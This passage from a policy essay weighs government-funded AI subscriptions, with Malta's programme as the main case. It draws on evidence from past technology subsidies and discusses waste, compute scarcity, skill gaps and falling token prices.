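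Take-up has been substantial. The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026) reported that 15,839 people had finished within seven weeks. Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva* reported that by November about 50,000 had applied and 32,000, roughly 6 per cent of the population, had finished. At the American list price, 32,000 ChatGPT Plus subscriptions would cost $7.7 million a year. The government refuses to publish its agreement with OpenAI, so the amount Malta actually paid is not public.

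These figures don't show whether anybody earned more, learned more or used the subscription. People who finish a voluntary course are probably keener on AI than those who don't, so comparing the two groups later would repeat the selection problem. Malaysia plans to give free AI subscriptions to 100,000 people aged 18 to 30, according to The Star's *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (2026). If more people apply than it can serve, it could avoid the selection problem by choosing recipients by lottery and comparing them with the applicants who missed out.

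In earlier technology programmes, take-up did not always bring a matching benefit. According to one FCC (2026) statement, E-Rate has narrowed the digital divide over nearly thirty years. Austan Goolsbee and Jonathan Guryan (2006) found that the programme increased the number of California classrooms with internet access by about two-thirds, but they detected no clear effect on test scores. Many places now limit technology in schools to improve pupils' welfare and results, according to a second FCC statement.

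A randomised experiment with home computers had a similar result. Robert Fairlie and Jonathan Robinson gave free computers to about half of 1,123 Californian schoolchildren who had none at home. Those who got one used computers much more, but their grades, test scores and attendance didn't change. In Romania, Ofer Malamud and Cristian Pop-Eleches compared families just above and just below the income limit for a computer voucher. Children whose families got the voucher had better computer skills but lower school grades.

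An AI plan may help its user more than a computer did in 2006, because it can do tasks for them that a computer then mostly couldn't. Cruces and colleagues' experiment in Argentina suggests that it does, but the less educated group's gain mostly depended on still having the assistant. If the same is true of Malta's recipients, many will lose their gains when the free year ends.

### Waste, scarcity and skill

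Some of the money would go to people who already pay. If 40 of every 100 recipients would have bought a $20-a-month plan anyway, the programme spends $2,000 a month on those 100 people and gives only 60 of them something new. Malta may have this problem with its students. More than 91 per cent of them use AI every week, according to Illum's *Aktar minn 91% tal-istudenti jużaw l-intelliġenza artifiċjali kull ġimgħa*, although many may use free versions. Limiting the subsidy to people on low incomes would reduce the waste, but it would add paperwork and probably lower take-up.

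A basic plan can also provide less compute than its users need. In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, the British writer O'Malley (2026) describes a $20 ChatGPT plan that stops responding for hours or days once the allowance runs out. The next plan offers five times as much use for $100, which O'Malley can't comfortably afford. Giving someone in this position the $20 plan for free would save them $20 but wouldn't give them more compute, unless they could put the subsidy towards a larger plan.

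Subsidies could also push up prices if compute is scarce. If every American adult used a $20 allowance in full, they would use about 3.7 billion tokens a second. That is about a fifth of what the chips in Epoch AI's estimate could generate with short requests, but seven times what they could generate with very long ones. This comparison exaggerates the strain, since the stock of chips has grown and reading tokens takes less compute than writing them. Demand may also be weaker than it looked. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, argues that the sharp fall in token prices raises doubts about "supposedly bottomless demand".

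Programmes can stretch a limited budget by using expensive models sparingly. Xu (2026), in *FairTutor*, tested an AI tutor that sends each question to a small model, checks the answer, and passes the question to GPT-5 if the answer still falls short after revision. On a five-point scale, the small model alone scored 4.40, GPT-5 alone 4.87 and the combination 4.76, at 28 per cent of the cost of GPT-5 alone. The same budget would cover about three and a half times as many questions as GPT-5 alone. The test used only 50 artificial questions, with GPT-5 scoring the answers, and didn't measure whether any student learned more.

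Lack of skill is the harder objection to subsidised access. Axios describes "know-nots", who use AI as a smarter search bar while power users build companies with it. More tokens won't change what such people ask for, and the weaker business owners in Kenya did worse with free AI advice. In *Why AI readiness requires digital literacy and inclusion*, Du and Turner Lee (2025) therefore want programmes to teach basic digital skills alongside AI literacy. Malta's two-hour course is a small step in that direction. It can explain how to question an answer, but it can't teach the expertise, such as an accountant's, needed to spot a doubtful one. But people can't practise directing agents until they can afford to run them, so access may have to come first.

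### Will the problem solve itself?

The strongest argument for doing nothing is that tokens will soon be nearly free without subsidies. jyn (2026), in *tokens too cheap to meter*, predicts that ordinary hardware will run models as good as today's frontier within three to six years. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) describes a precedent, in which cheap mobile phones and wireless networks closed much of the earlier digital divide. But jyn also expects quality and access to become the main limits on AI use very soon, and cheaper tokens would not remove either limit.

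Falling prices would make a guaranteed minimum cheaper to provide. An allowance of 36 million tokens cost about $41 a month in March and $20 in October. The government could keep the allowance fixed and save money, but recipients would fall behind as ordinary tasks came to need more tokens. If it kept spending $20 a month on each allowance, recipients would get more tokens each year, but so would people with larger budgets.

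How much a delay matters depends on what the user needs AI for. Someone who wants help with a household budget loses little by waiting a year for a better free model. But Frazier's restaurant owner is facing eviction and can't wait a year for help answering the notice.
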